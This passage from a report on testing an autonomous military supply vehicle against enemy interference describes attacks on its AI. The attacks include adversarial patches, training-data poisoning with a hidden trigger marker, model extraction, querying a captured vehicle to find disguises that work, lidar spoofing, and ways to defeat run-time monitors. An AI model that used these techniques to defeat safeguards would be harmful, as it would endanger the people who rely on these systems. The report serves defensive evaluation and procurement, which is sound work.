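Most of these methods also assume that the tester starts with a clean image. In the field, the image may already contain a patch, and MRCert addresses this problem. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image. The example vehicle travels 10 m in that time, which is more than the distance in which it has to react to a ditch.

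A vehicle also needs to know where objects are, which a label for a whole photograph doesn't show. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes ObjectSeeker, a defence for detectors that locate objects. It hides parts of the image without knowing the adversarial patch's shape or position, then runs an ordinary detector. Zheng and colleagues point out that its guarantee still assumes a limited number and size of patches. In their comparison with one patch per image, a detector with ObjectSeeker scored 69 out of 100, and the best defence without a guarantee scored 87.

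The system with the lower score may still be the better purchase. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) explains that adaptive attacks invented later cannot undermine a certified guarantee. But the guarantee holds only for the patches it describes. A net that fills a tenth of the picture is five times the size of the patches in most of these tests. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) still certifies 29.9% to 57.3% of images against patches 96 pixels wide, but it guarantees only that the correct label stays among the model's top few answers.

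To rely on any of these guarantees, the buyer needs a proof that an independent mathematician has checked, the certified accuracy on images from the actual route, and a measurement of how much of the picture the enemy's 50 m² of material would fill.

### Cross-checking of sensors

Two sensors that measure the same thing should agree within their normal errors. For position, the software can raise an alarm when the satellite position $x_s$ and the lidar-based position $x_l$ differ by more than three standard deviations:

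$$|x_s-x_l|>3\sqrt{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_l^2}$$

In a village, with errors of 2 m for the satellite receiver and 0.5 m for the lidar, the alarm sounds at a difference of 6.2 m. In a featureless field, where the lidar error rises to 5 m, it sounds only at 16 m. The example clause requires a report before the position error exceeds 10 m, so this check would meet the clause in the village but not in the field.

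Two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which of them is wrong. A third allows a vote, which helps only if the enemy cannot mislead two at once. Smoke hides an obstacle from the camera and scatters the lidar's pulses. A thermal imager can see through many kinds of smoke, but the other two sensors would outvote it. (Some military smoke blocks heat radiation as well.)

Suppose each of three sensors misses a log 5% of the time. If the misses are independent, all three miss it together only 0.0125% of the time. Now suppose smoke is present on 1% of runs and blinds all three sensors on half of those. The combined failure rate is then at least 0.5%, or 40 times as high. An enemy with smoke grenades can make smoke much more common.

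A false satellite position can also spread through the software. If the software uses it to correct the lidar-based position, the two will agree but both will be wrong. The false position can lead the software to select the wrong part of the map, so that the vehicle looks for landmarks in the wrong place. Some vehicles use satellite time to match camera images with lidar scans, so a false time would disrupt both. The supplier should keep at least one position estimate that never uses satellite data.

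Lopez Pellicer and colleagues consider industry practice against satellite spoofing, lidar attacks and false messages on the onboard network relatively mature. That view is hard to reconcile with a case in which a self-driving vehicle under lidar attack hit an inflatable car. The buyer should ask for a list of everything the sensors share, including power, clock, map and position estimate. The tester can then attack each shared item as well as each sensor, and count missed attacks and false alarms.

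### Navigation without satellites

Without satellite positioning, the vehicle has to track its own movement, and the error grows with distance. If wheel measurements are off by 1% (an illustrative figure), the error reaches 10 m after 1 km and 100 m by the end of the 10 km route. A heading error of half a degree adds 87 m to the side over the same route. Motion sensors alone are worse over a long journey, because a constant error $b$ in measured acceleration produces a position error of $\tfrac12bt^2$ after time $t$. An error of 0.001 m/s² grows to almost 3 km in 40 minutes.

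The vehicle therefore has to correct its position estimate against a map, in this example at least once every kilometre. Snow, shelling or a newly built earth wall can make the map out of date, and a laser attack on the lidar can corrupt the match.

The simplest protection against satellite jamming and spoofing is to ignore the satellite receiver altogether, if the vehicle can complete its route without it. Testers should check this by running complete missions with the receiver switched off from the start, including over open ground and ground that has changed since the map was made. They should record the largest position error as well as the average.

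### Jam-resistant antennas

A jam-resistant antenna has several receiving elements. A signal from one side reaches each element at a slightly different time. The electronics delay and combine the elements' outputs so that signals from the jammer's direction cancel out, while those from the satellites remain. In principle, an antenna with $N$ elements can cancel jammers in $N-1$ directions, but reflections from buildings use up some of these.

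If the antenna weakens the jamming a thousandfold, the jammer's range over open ground shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1000}\approx32$, because signal power falls with the square of distance. A jammer that would otherwise work at 10 km works only within about 300 m, where soldiers can more easily find and attack it.

Spoofing is harder to cancel because a careful spoofer transmits signals only slightly stronger than the real ones. The antenna can still help by measuring where signals come from, since real satellites are spread across the sky and a single spoofer's signals all arrive from one direction.

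The antenna makes a complete loss of usable satellite signals less likely, but it does not help the supplier pass the jamming test in the example clause, which assumes that no signal is usable anywhere on the route. The buyer can credit the antenna in the ranking of threats, based on measurements with several jammers in different directions while the antenna is on a moving, tilting vehicle.

### Run-time monitors

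A run-time monitor is a small program that checks the driving software while the vehicle is moving. If the next command would break a safety rule, the monitor hands control to a simpler controller, which might only brake or reverse over the last few metres travelled. Engineers can test these two small parts far more thoroughly than the learned software, so they don't have to prove that the learned software is always right.

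A typical rule is that the vehicle must be able to stop within the ground it has checked. At speed $v$, with reaction time $t_r$ and braking deceleration $a$, the stopping distance is

$$d=v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 4.2 m/s, the example vehicle needs 4.2 m to stop, assuming illustrative values of 0.3 seconds for reaction time and 3 m/s² for deceleration. If a ditch appears 8 m ahead, the monitor has about 0.9 seconds to act before the vehicle can no longer stop in time.

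The monitor can respond to a dangerous command whatever caused it, so it is useful against all six threats. But if it uses the same height map as the planner, a net over a ditch can hide the ditch from both. The monitor therefore needs separate data, such as from a second lidar or a sensor that detects the front wheels dropping. It also needs its own computer and a direct connection to the brakes, because on the Norwegian vehicle Tor a single compromised component could send false brake messages. An enemy can also trigger the monitor deliberately, so the simple controller has to leave the vehicle somewhere it can survive.

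False alarms are the hardest part of the requirement. A 40-minute mission has 24,000 checks at ten per second. The clause allows one false alarm in 20 undisturbed missions, or one in 480,000 checks. A threshold of three standard deviations, as in the position check above, would produce one false alarm in about 370 checks if the errors follow a normal curve. The supplier could raise the threshold or wait for several alarms in a row, but either change delays detection.

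A tester can check the monitor by replacing the planner with one built to give dangerous commands and counting how many get through. The buyer also needs the time from fault to handover, the false alarm rate over many ordinary missions, and proof that the simple controller works while the sensors are under attack. On the armed variant, a separate monitor should be able to block the trigger when the link drops or someone changes the gun's mode.

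### Human takeover

Operator takeover helps against misleading objects and spoofing. An operator may recognise a suspicious net that the perception model has never seen, or notice that the camera shows a forest where the map shows a field. Takeover helps little when the enemy jams the link or dazzles the cameras.

Time also limits operator takeover. If the operator needs five seconds to look at the screen and understand the situation, the vehicle travels 21 m in that time, while a ditch may not become visible until it is 8 m away. Takeover therefore cannot replace automatic braking, which has to stop the vehicle before the operator decides how to continue.

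An operator who has learned to wait for the monitor's alarm will probably miss the attacks that the monitor misses. If each catches 90% of attacks when tested alone, together they will therefore probably catch fewer than the 99% that a supplier would calculate by treating them as independent. The only good evidence of how much the operator adds is a trial with ordinary soldiers who have watched uneventful drives for hours and do not know when, or whether, an attack will come. The tester should record how many attacks the soldiers notice without an alarm, how long they take, and how often they take over unnecessarily. For the armed variant, the same kind of trial can replace the earlier assumption that an operator catches nine in ten of the gun's mistakes.

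## Planning the tests

A test plan lists the attacks that testers will try on the vehicle, and at what stage and how many times they will try each one. In the United States, three Department of Defense documents cover most of this work. The department's manuals state what it requires, and its guidebooks describe how to do it (CSIAC, 2025). Manual 5000.101 covers operational and live fire tests of systems with AI. Manual 5000.103, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), issued under the department's newer name, the Department of War, applies to all its systems, including the unarmed supply vehicle. The third document is a 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems.

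Neither manual sets a number of runs, so testers have to calculate it. The rules may also change. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, concludes that the department needs to update its policies to support more modern testing.

### Five stages, from stored images to soldiers

Tests that cover a huge number of situations rely on simplifying assumptions, and the most accurate tests are slow, expensive and few. The Department of Defense's guidebook therefore recommends starting with large batches of cheap tests on single components, then using the results to choose the conditions for the expensive ones.

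In the model-only stage, testers run the perception model on stored images. If they have the model's weights, they can use them to calculate attacks. They can also add photographs of real nets. These tests show where the model is weak, but not what the vehicle would have done, because they leave out the lidar and the planner. For this stage, the guidebook refers testers to a companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

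**Model within the vehicle.** Engineers often compress a model to fit the vehicle's computer. Manual 5000.101 has testers consider the effects, since the compressed version may give different answers from the one that passed the first stage. On a bench, testers can feed sensor data to the real computer at normal speed and check that its decisions arrive in time. They can also connect to the onboard network and send false brake messages, as the Norwegian researchers did on Tor. Testers can learn little on a bench about how hard it would be for the enemy to aim a laser at the moving vehicle, because a bench does not pitch and roll.

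In simulation, testers can run thousands of complete missions, including ones that would wreck a real vehicle. But a simulated enemy uses only the methods that somebody programmed, so a simulated Marine would have hidden under a cardboard box only if a programmer had thought of it first.

**Test range.** Testers run the real vehicle against real nets and jammers on closed ground, where they can repeat each attack under similar conditions. Most of the evidence for the 90% arrival rate has to come from these tests. Testers can also run the real vehicle while software adds simulated threats, such as false lidar points, to its sensor data. This is safer than using a real laser, but it bypasses the lidar's receiver, so it cannot show whether a real laser would produce those points.

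In the operational test, ordinary soldiers deliver loads in a realistic exercise while a red team plays the enemy. This is the only stage in which both sides freely adapt to each other. The test has few runs and many conditions change at once, so it is often hard to tell which attack caused a failure.

Before the range tests, the team should also look for hazards in its own procedures. The guidebook describes a team that, between the mandatory safety reviews and the flight tests, analysed an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some of the issues were ambiguous handovers between human and software, which could equally affect a supply vehicle under supervised autonomy.

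The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) divides the work differently. Its *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) describes four kinds of testing: of the model, of its integration into a system, of how well the system helps people do their work, and of the system on representative missions (the operational test). The definition of the operational test calls for "realistic adversaries", and the integration tests include security. Each stage should include attacks, because a buyer who waited until the operational test to bring in an enemy would discover that nets defeat the perception model only when the vehicle was nearly finished and fixes cost the most.

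### Data sets, access and records

Manual 5000.101 distinguishes four data sets:

| Data set | Use | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer trains the model on it | Developer; testers get access |
| Validation | The developer adjusts the training settings with it | Developer; testers get access |
| Test | Both sides check the trained model on it | Developer and testers |
| Independent test | Testers judge operational performance with it | Testers only |

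The independent set must not share any items with the other three. It must represent real operations and include both familiar and new kinds of examples, and the testers add to it over time. The programme manager and the test organisations appoint a trusted agent to help maintain the data. If the supplier had the independent set, it could adjust the model to do well on those particular images, even without intending to cheat.

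The rule against shared items does not keep near-duplicates out of the test set. A camera that records 24 images a second on the example vehicle takes one every 17 cm. Dividing these images at random among the sets would satisfy the rule, but nearly every test image would have an almost identical neighbour in the training data. The buyer should require the independent images to come from different tracks and different days.

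Testers also need access to the model's internals. Under the manual, test organisations are to work with the programme manager on contract terms that give them the training and validation data, the model's structure and learned values, and the training settings. The terms should also cover the software emulations and interface documents needed for simulation. The Tor researchers lacked full access. Buyers can negotiate such access much more easily before they sign the contract.

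The test strategy includes two short documents. A data card records where the data came from and how it was collected and labelled. A model card gives the model's intended use, its limits and its measured performance in various conditions. If the example vehicle's data card listed no images of snow, the red team would know to test in snow first. An enemy would find the cards just as useful, so the supplier should protect them like the model itself.

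### The four attacks that the manual names

The Department of Defense's manual requires survivability tests to use techniques for countering AI, and names data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction. Its glossary defines poisoning and evasion as attacks. But it defines interrogation as questioning an AI system and extraction as using AI to retrieve information from data, both ordinary uses. Since the manual lists them with attacks, interrogation presumably means querying the model to learn how to deceive it, and extraction presumably means stealing the model or its data. The buyer should write these meanings into the plan, because otherwise a tester could meet the requirement by asking the model a few harmless questions.

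| Attack | Test on the example vehicle (illustrative) | Result to record |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Alter 250 images in a copy of the training data, retrain the model and place the marker beside a bog | Missions completed with and without the marker |
| Interrogation | Show 10,000 pictures to the cameras of a "captured" vehicle | Number of pictures before the testers find a disguise that works |
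| Evasion | Hang nets within the budget of 50 m² and one night's work | Missions completed |
| Extraction | Copy the model from the captured computer, or train a substitute on its answers | Whether attacks designed on the copy also work on the vehicle |

According to the manual, training on the same data several times may produce different models. If one poisoned model does not respond to the marker, that is therefore weak evidence that the next one will not respond either. Testers should retrain the model several times, and the supplier has to include the computing cost in its price.

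### What the cyber manual adds

The Department of War's Manual 5000.103 calls for a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again, with testers who are independent of the developers. After each fix, they check that it works and has not opened a new weakness. Several of its rules matter for the example vehicle:

- When possible, testers get direct access to the actual tactical vehicle, in a realistic configuration.
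- They measure its normal performance before they attack it. They may also search it for malicious code that is already there.
- They test with links that are slow, intermittent or broken.
- They assess the effect of exploiting several weaknesses at once.
- The programme manager plans for disposable or restorable equipment if a test could destroy something. Without it, testers have to stop before they learn how much damage an enemy could do, as happened with Tor's generator.

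Test plans have to account for both the enemy's most likely course of action and its most dangerous one. For the supply vehicle, the most likely might be an attack on one radio link. The most dangerous might be a tampered update that reaches the whole fleet, which a plan based only on likelihood would leave out.

For AI, the manual tells planners to consider model extraction and the poisoning of training data and model parameters. "Consider" is a weaker duty than "include", the word used in the older Manual 5000.101, so a buyer who wants these tests should cite that manual.

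The cyber manual also forbids leaving a component out of a plan because the testers know it will fail. The guidebook advises that a test yields little useful evidence if its result is already known, which makes sense while engineers are looking for the limit of what the vehicle can do. If nets already defeat it every time in daylight, the engineers gain little by trying again at dusk. But if testers dropped the nets from an acceptance test, the report would contain only successes, and the acceptance authority might never hear of the problem.

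### Adversarial testing and run-time assurance

In the Department of Defense's guidebook, adversarial testing means using simulated enemy forces and AI to search for weaknesses. Testers repeat the search with different kinds of attack as they learn more about the system. They also check whether its defences work as layers. On the example vehicle, they could switch off the position cross-check and test whether the run-time monitor alone detects a false position.

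The guidebook lists two drawbacks besides the cost of staff and equipment. The testers' assumptions about the enemy may be wrong, and repeated attacks wear out the vehicle, so the programme may need extra vehicles. A supplier who provides only one prototype in effect limits how hard anyone can test it.

Run-time monitoring, which the guidebook calls run-time assurance, lets testers try riskier attacks without losing the vehicle. The guidebook also says that certification needs less evidence about the driving software if the vehicle carries a validated monitor in service.

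That concession is more useful for accidents than for attacks. A monitor that stops the vehicle before a ditch prevents a crash, but the load still does not arrive, so the monitor does not reduce the number of runs testers need to show the 90% rate. The guidebook also notes that the monitor needs its own verification and that its safety limits are hard to define. If testers fit a monitor only for the trials, they should count each run in which it intervenes as a failure, because the fielded vehicle will not have one.

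### Calculating the number of runs

Let $R$ be the required success rate and $C$ the required confidence. A vehicle whose true rate is exactly $R$ completes $n$ independent runs without a failure with probability $R^n$. The test reaches confidence $C$ when this probability is at most $1-C$, which gives

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

For the supply vehicle's 90% at 80% confidence, the result is 15.3, so the testers need 16 runs. If the plan allows one failure, the condition becomes

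$$R^n+n(1-R)R^{n-1}\le 1-C$$

and they need 29. Showing 99% at 95% confidence takes 299 runs without a failure.

Sixteen runs is the cheapest test, but it often rejects a good vehicle. Suppose that the vehicle succeeds in 98% of missions under each of the six threats, well above the requirement:

| Failures allowed per threat | Runs per threat | Runs for six threats | Chance of passing one threat | Chance of passing all six |
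|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 96 | 72% | 14% |
| 1 | 29 | 174 | 89% | 48% |
| 2 | 42 | 252 | 95% | 73% |

All three tests give the buyer the same protection against a vehicle that only just misses 90%. The extra runs mainly protect the supplier, who will either ask for them or charge for the risk of failing. The plan has to set the number of allowed failures before testing starts. If a tester starts with 16 runs, has one failure and then extends the test to 29, a weak vehicle gets a second chance to pass and the confidence falls below 80%.

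The plan also needs undisturbed runs. The example clause allows one false alarm in 20 such missions. Showing compliance at 80% confidence takes 32 missions without a false alarm, and the same missions provide the data on normal performance that the cyber manual calls for.

An enemy can also combine threats, such as satellite jamming and a laser attack on the lidar. Six threats form 15 pairs, which at 16 runs each add $15\times16=240$ runs. At an illustrative four runs a day, the 96 single-threat runs take 24 days and the paired runs take another 60. The example clause covers each threat separately, so the buyer could not reject a vehicle for failing under a pair unless the contract also covered pairs.

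The armed variant needs about 3,000 attempts for each of the six threats, or about 18,000 in total, far more than a test range could carry out in a reasonable time.

### An enemy does not choose at random

These formulas assume each run is a random draw from the conditions that matter, which is reasonable for mud and weather but not for an enemy's actions.

Suppose there are 20 ways to hang a net within the budget, and the vehicle always handles 19 of them but always fails at the last. If a tester picks one at random for each run, the vehicle has a 44% chance of 16 successes in a row, since $0.95^{16}\approx0.44$, and would then pass the test. But an enemy who finds the twentieth way can stop every vehicle. More random runs would probably expose the weakness, but they would still measure the average success rate of 95%, not the zero success rate against that enemy.

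A better plan has two phases. The red team first searches for the most harmful attack that the budget allows. The testers then repeat that attack, unchanged, in 16 new runs. The search runs should not count, because an attack that stopped the vehicle once may have done so by chance. The 80% confidence then applies to the worst attack that this red team found in the time it had. More runs would not extend it to attacks that nobody tried.

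The natural conditions should vary across the 16 runs, because 16 runs at the same ditch on the same afternoon are hardly better than one. The guidebook estimates that an autonomous system could meet billions or trillions of combinations of conditions. Manual 5000.101 mentions combinatorial testing, which covers interactions between conditions systematically. Five conditions, such as light, weather, surface, slope and load, with four values each, give $4^5=1{,}024$ combinations. A suitable set of 16 runs includes every pair of values from different conditions exactly once, but it can still miss a failure that needs three conditions together, such as low sun, wet ground and a heavy load.

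### Reducing field runs with simulation

The safest use of simulation is to choose which pairs of threats to test in the field. Testers can simulate all 15 pairs and take only the three most harmful to the range, which cuts the field runs on pairs from 240 to 48. If the simulator ranks the pairs wrongly, a dangerous pair may never reach the range. To check the ranking, testers could also run one or two pairs that the simulator rated harmless.

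A bolder approach is to count simulated missions as evidence. The guidebook recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier knowledge with new results. Suppose the buyer decides that a large batch of successful simulated missions counts as eight field runs, leaving eight to carry out. A vehicle with a true success rate of 90% would pass those eight 43% of the time. The rest of the confidence depends on the simulator, and there is no formula for how much a simulated run should count. The guidebook describes simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against using it as a replacement.

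The guidebook recommends independent, government-owned simulators over a developer's own, because a developer has an interest in good results. It also recommends running the vehicle's actual software in the simulation when practical. Some driving software works properly only in real time, so speeding up the simulation may make the results unrealistic. At normal speed, 18,000 missions of 40 minutes would take 500 days on one computer, though many computers can share the work.

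### Checking a simulator of attacked sensors

A simulator that reproduces ordinary driving may not reproduce attacks accurately. A simple lidar simulator calculates where each pulse would hit and returns the distance. A real attack works on the receiver, so the simulator cannot reproduce it without a model of the receiver. A simulated camera image may turn white in bright light but lack the streaks and reflections that a laser causes in a real lens. In the tests with the patterned model car, the attack did worse in reality than in simulation. An error in that direction makes the vehicle look weaker than it is, which is less dangerous for the buyer than making it look stronger.

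The guidebook recommends comparing the spread of simulated and live results as well as their average. Complete missions provide too few results for a good comparison. If the simulator predicts 95% success and the vehicle completes 14 of 16 real missions, the prediction could easily be right, since a vehicle with a true success rate of 95% would complete 14 or fewer about 19% of the time. But a true rate of 85% would also fit the result.

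Sensor data gives much more to compare. A lidar that scans ten times a second produces 24,000 scans in a 40-minute mission. The check can therefore proceed in three steps:

1. *Sensor*: attack a real lidar on the range and record how many points vanish or appear, where, and for how long. Repeat the attack in the simulator and compare the averages and the spread at each distance.
2. *Perception*: run the vehicle's software on both recordings and compare how often it misses the obstacle.
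3. *Mission*: compare complete runs, mainly to catch large errors that the first two steps missed.

Successive scans resemble one another, so 24,000 scans amount to far fewer independent measurements, but still many more than 16 missions. The testers should adjust the simulator with one set of attacks and check it with another. Otherwise they learn only that the simulator can reproduce the data they fitted it to.

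A program that searches a simulator for successful attacks will also find attacks that work only because of errors in the simulator, so testers have to repeat the best ones on the range. If the results disagree, the guidebook says the cause is usually a flaw in the simulation, which the team should fix before rerunning the earlier batch. The cyber manual similarly has simulation teams verify the weaknesses they find against data from tests of the real system.

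### How test plans go wrong

Test data can leak through reported scores, even if the supplier never sees the images. Suppose the supplier submits 20 equally good versions of a model, and the testers report each version's score on 1,000 independent test images. If the true accuracy is 90% and the versions make independent errors, the best score will on average be nearly two percentage points too high by luck alone. The plan should limit the number of attempts and have the testers report only a pass or a fail. Data could also leak through the labelling company if it labels both the training images and the test images.

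Repeated attempts cause the same problem in the field. A vehicle whose true success rate is 85% has only a 7% chance of completing 16 runs without a failure. But if the supplier can make a trivial change and try again, the chance of passing within five attempts is 32%. After a failure, the supplier should have to explain the cause and show that the fix addresses it before the count restarts from zero.

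Weak attacks are hard to notice because the vehicle appears to have passed the test. If a jammer's cable is loose, the vehicle will complete every run. An ordinary satellite receiver beside the track would reveal the fault, and a light sensor mounted next to the lidar can show whether a laser hit the lidar. A run should count only if the instruments confirm that the attack reached the vehicle.

An attack can do more harm below its strongest setting. A slow spoofing drift, for example, is harder to detect than the fastest one the budget allows, so the plan should include several speeds below the limit.

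An average score can hide a failure almost completely. The example vehicle's camera takes 57,600 images on an undisturbed journey. If a net becomes visible from 15 m, it appears in about 86 of them. A model that gets those 86 wrong and the rest right scores 99.85%, but the vehicle still drives into the ditch. The plan should require a separate score for the images that show the attack.

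## Field trials against a simulated enemy

In a red-team trial, a red team attacks the real vehicle on open ground while a blue team tries to complete the mission with it. The red team can change its methods between runs, as an enemy would, so it may find attacks missing from the test plan. Armed forces publish little about such trials. The best documented are SABER, an American research programme that is still under way, and a 2023 trial in South Australia by Australia, Britain and the United States.

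### Baseline runs

The blue team first drives the course with no enemy present. *TravSUITE* (2026), a study of off-road navigation, shows one way to do this. Its researchers sent a full-size all-terrain vehicle as fast as possible through waypoints that forced it on and off the trail, through vegetation and past man-made obstacles. If somebody called for an intervention, a safety operator drove the vehicle past the obstacle by remote control, then switched the autonomy back on. The researchers recorded the average and top speeds while the software was driving.

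The ground can change between the baseline and the attack. Suppose the example vehicle averages 15 km/h on a dry track and 12 km/h after rain. If the blue team drives its baseline on a dry day and the red team attacks on a wet one, the vehicle will be 20% slower during the attack even if the attack has no effect. The trial's director should therefore schedule undisturbed and attacked runs on the same day, in random order, without telling the operator which is which.

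Baseline runs should also cover the lower speeds that an attack might force on the vehicle, because slower driving is not always safer. In simulations for *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), raising the speed sometimes increased the share of successful runs.

### Access and the choice of attacks

The rules of access define what the red team may know and touch. A team that starts with no inside knowledge or access shows how hard it is to get in, but it may use up the whole trial trying. The acceptance authority then cannot tell whether the vehicle is robust or the trial was too short. A team that starts with the model's learned parameters can find the most harmful attack sooner, but its success does not show that an enemy could obtain those parameters.

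In American cyber security testing, testers first cooperate with the system's developers and later act as a real adversary would. A trial of the example vehicle could follow the same order. Alternatively, the red team could start with no access and be given the model on the third day if it had not already obtained it. The trial report should state which attacks succeeded before the handover.

The red team can sensibly take its first attacks from the threat ranking and keep them within the budget set in the requirement. It should then be free to drop attacks that have little effect and combine those that work.

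### Safety limits

*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes attacks on a self-driving car, carried out with special permission on closed roads in an industrial park. One person operated the car, another watched for pedestrians and traffic while holding a remote emergency brake, and a third ran the attacks. When the team used a bright flashlight against the car, it also had to keep the light out of pedestrians' eyes, and a laser needs stricter precautions.

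The red team's jamming can accidentally disable a remote brake that works by radio. If the vehicle stops whenever it loses the brake's radio signal, as AlphaTruck does, every successful jamming run ends in an emergency stop, and the team learns nothing about how the software would have coped. The brake needs a frequency that the red team must not jam, or the vehicle needs a safety driver on board.

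Safety precautions can also distort the results. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* reports real-vehicle tests of only the easier of its scenarios, partly because an autonomous climb seemed less dangerous than a descent. Limited time in the test area allowed five trials of each method at 4.0 m/s and nine at 4.5 m/s. A red team under similar pressure may well drop its most dangerous attack, which is often the one that matters most. Sometimes it can use a harmless substitute, such as a net over a shallow trench, which looks much the same to the sensors as a net over a deep ditch but doesn't destroy the vehicle. The trial report should list every attack that the team left out for safety.

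### Measurement and repair

Average speed alone can hide an attack's effect if the timekeeper counts only the periods when the software is driving. Suppose the red team hangs nets that make the example vehicle stop ten times, and the operator needs three minutes each time to take over and drive past. The journey takes about 70 minutes and the load arrives late, but the recorded average speed is still 15 km/h.

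*PIVOT* (2026) uses the mean distance between interventions, which is the distance the vehicle drives by itself divided by the number of times a person steps in. This measure would reveal the problem, and in this case it would be about 1 km. The red team should record arrivals, journey times and interventions, along with the time and money each attack took.

After a repair, the red team first repeats the successful attack unchanged and then tries to get round the repair. The blue team also has to repeat the baseline, because a repair can cause new failures. Euromaidan Press' *TWZ* (2025) describes Ukrainian tests of seven ground robot models controlled through fibre-optic cable to counter jamming. The robots withstood the jamming but stalled when the cables caught on debris and vegetation, a failure that a trial repeating only the jamming would have missed.

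### SABER's premise

DARPA is funding the most ambitious public attempt to organise field trials against a simulated enemy. Its solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), argues that earlier research gives an upper bound on the effect of attacks on AI, and that nobody knows whether attacks in the field would reach it. Laboratory researchers usually control exactly what the model receives and often have its learned parameters, whereas an enemy would first have to gain access and then cope with field conditions.

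Laboratory results probably show the most that any one technique can achieve in the field with given equipment. A printed pattern, for example, is unlikely to work better beside a muddy track than in the laboratory where it was designed. Laboratory results are less convincing as a limit on what an enemy can do, because better aiming equipment has already extended the reach of lidar attacks, and an enemy can combine methods or use tricks that researchers seldom study, such as a cardboard box. DARPA wants the red team to combine attacks, which could do more damage than any single laboratory result suggests.

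SABER's red team has four groups of methods:

- *Physical*: changing the surroundings, for example with a patch on glare-resistant material that keeps its colours accurate.
- *Adversarial AI*: calculating inputs that make a model err.
- *Cyber*: breaking into computers to copy a model, or to alter it or its training data.
- *Electronic warfare*: using emissions to corrupt what the sensors measure.

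The team could attack the example vehicle by copying the perception model from a poorly protected server, using the copy to design a pattern, and placing a printout of it beside the track. DARPA calls such a sequence an AI kill chain. In a presentation, Bastian (2025), the programme's manager, identifies eight points of attack, ranging from altering the surroundings so that the vehicle collects misleading training data to placing a trigger where it will drive. A poisoned model might still do well on a test range and fail only in one kind of terrain.

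SABER covers only attacks that act through an AI component. That includes breaking into a computer to alter the model so that the vehicle steers wrongly, but not taking over the steering directly. A vehicle could therefore do very well in SABER and still stop when it receives a false brake message like those the Norwegian researchers sent to Tor. SABER also concentrates on discriminative models, which classify or measure what is in their input, and leaves out generative AI.

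### No access in advance

The solicitation does not guarantee the red team passwords, backdoors in the sensors or model weights before an attack. DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) for bidders says the exercises will include white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. DARPA does not define "hidden-box", but it used the term when answering a question about "no box", so it presumably means that the red team cannot even query the model.

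White-box access is hard to reconcile with withholding the weights. The most likely explanation is that the red team has to gain access itself in some runs and is given information in others, so that DARPA can compare the results. The comparison would be valuable to a buyer, because protecting the model on a captured vehicle would matter far more if attacks worked only with white-box access than if a team with no access did almost as well.

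The red team gets general information about the vehicle and learns from each experiment, but it cannot consult the blue team during the exercise. The red team must consider several sensors at once. DARPA plans to vary how easily the blue team could notice the attacks, and to test data pipelines that the red team has poisoned. DARPA does not guarantee that the blue team will train on the poisoned data.

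### Nine months against a ground vehicle

SABER lasts 24 months, starting with four months of preparation. The first exercise then sets the red team against an autonomous ground vehicle for nine months, and a second exercise does the same with drones. The blue team tries to drive the vehicle to a goal over increasingly difficult terrain at the highest average autonomous speed, while the red team tries to reduce that speed. The planned sensors are similar to the example vehicle's and include cameras, a thermal imager, lidar, radar and satellite navigation.

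| Month of the exercise | Red team's tools | Target for the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Existing tools only | Sets the baseline |
| 3 | Tools developed for SABER | 10% above baseline |
| 6 | Tools developed for SABER | 20% above baseline |
| 9 | Tools developed for SABER | 40% above baseline |

Each experiment lasts about a week. Several companies supply the attack tools, one company combines them into a toolkit, and a government team plans and carries out the attacks. Other DARPA or government research groups provide the vehicles.

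Bastian hypothesizes that a red team with these tools can assess a vehicle more effectively than one without them. The timetable is a weak test of this, because by month nine the team will also have watched the vehicle for eight months, so a higher score could come from familiarity. The government team could separate the effect of the tools from that of familiarity by repeating the month-one attacks in month nine, or by bringing in a second team that knows the vehicle but has only the old tools, though the published plan doesn't mention either method.

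Repairs to the vehicle could also make the comparison less clear. Making the vehicle more robust is outside SABER's scope, but the red team will share its findings with the blue team, which may well act on them. One bidder assumed that the vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's programme for fast off-road autonomy, and the agency did not correct the assumption. According to DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026), retraining a model for new terrain used to take weeks and can now take a day. If the target is a RACER vehicle, the blue team could retrain its model between experiments, including on ground that the red team has already altered.

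### Contracts and results

Three companies are publicly known to have won contracts. HigherGov's contract database page *HR001126CE029* (2026) lists a Lockheed Martin contract worth up to $4,699,075 over two years from 1 February 2026, awarded after 51 bids. BAE Systems won a $3,888,370 contract on the same date, according to GovernmentContracts.us' *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks with Scientific Systems Company. The three contracts total about $12.6 million. The public notices do not name the company that will build the combined toolkit.

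If February 2026 was the programme's first month, the ground exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027, and three of its four experiments should have taken place by the end of November. DARPA does not seem to have published any results by early December. Much of the work is secret and participants need DARPA's approval to publish, so the lack of a published success rate is no evidence that the attacks failed.

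Testers may receive the findings even if the public does not. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* lists US Cyber Command, the National Security Agency and the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation among DARPA's partners. An American programme office buying a ground vehicle should ask the Director's office what it has learned.

### Working through the score

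DARPA measures the red team with a single number, which it calls AI red team effectiveness:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of generating and delivering the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1. The weights $\theta$ add up to 1 and reflect how much each quantity matters in the exercise. A strong, fast and cheap attack makes the denominator small and the score high.

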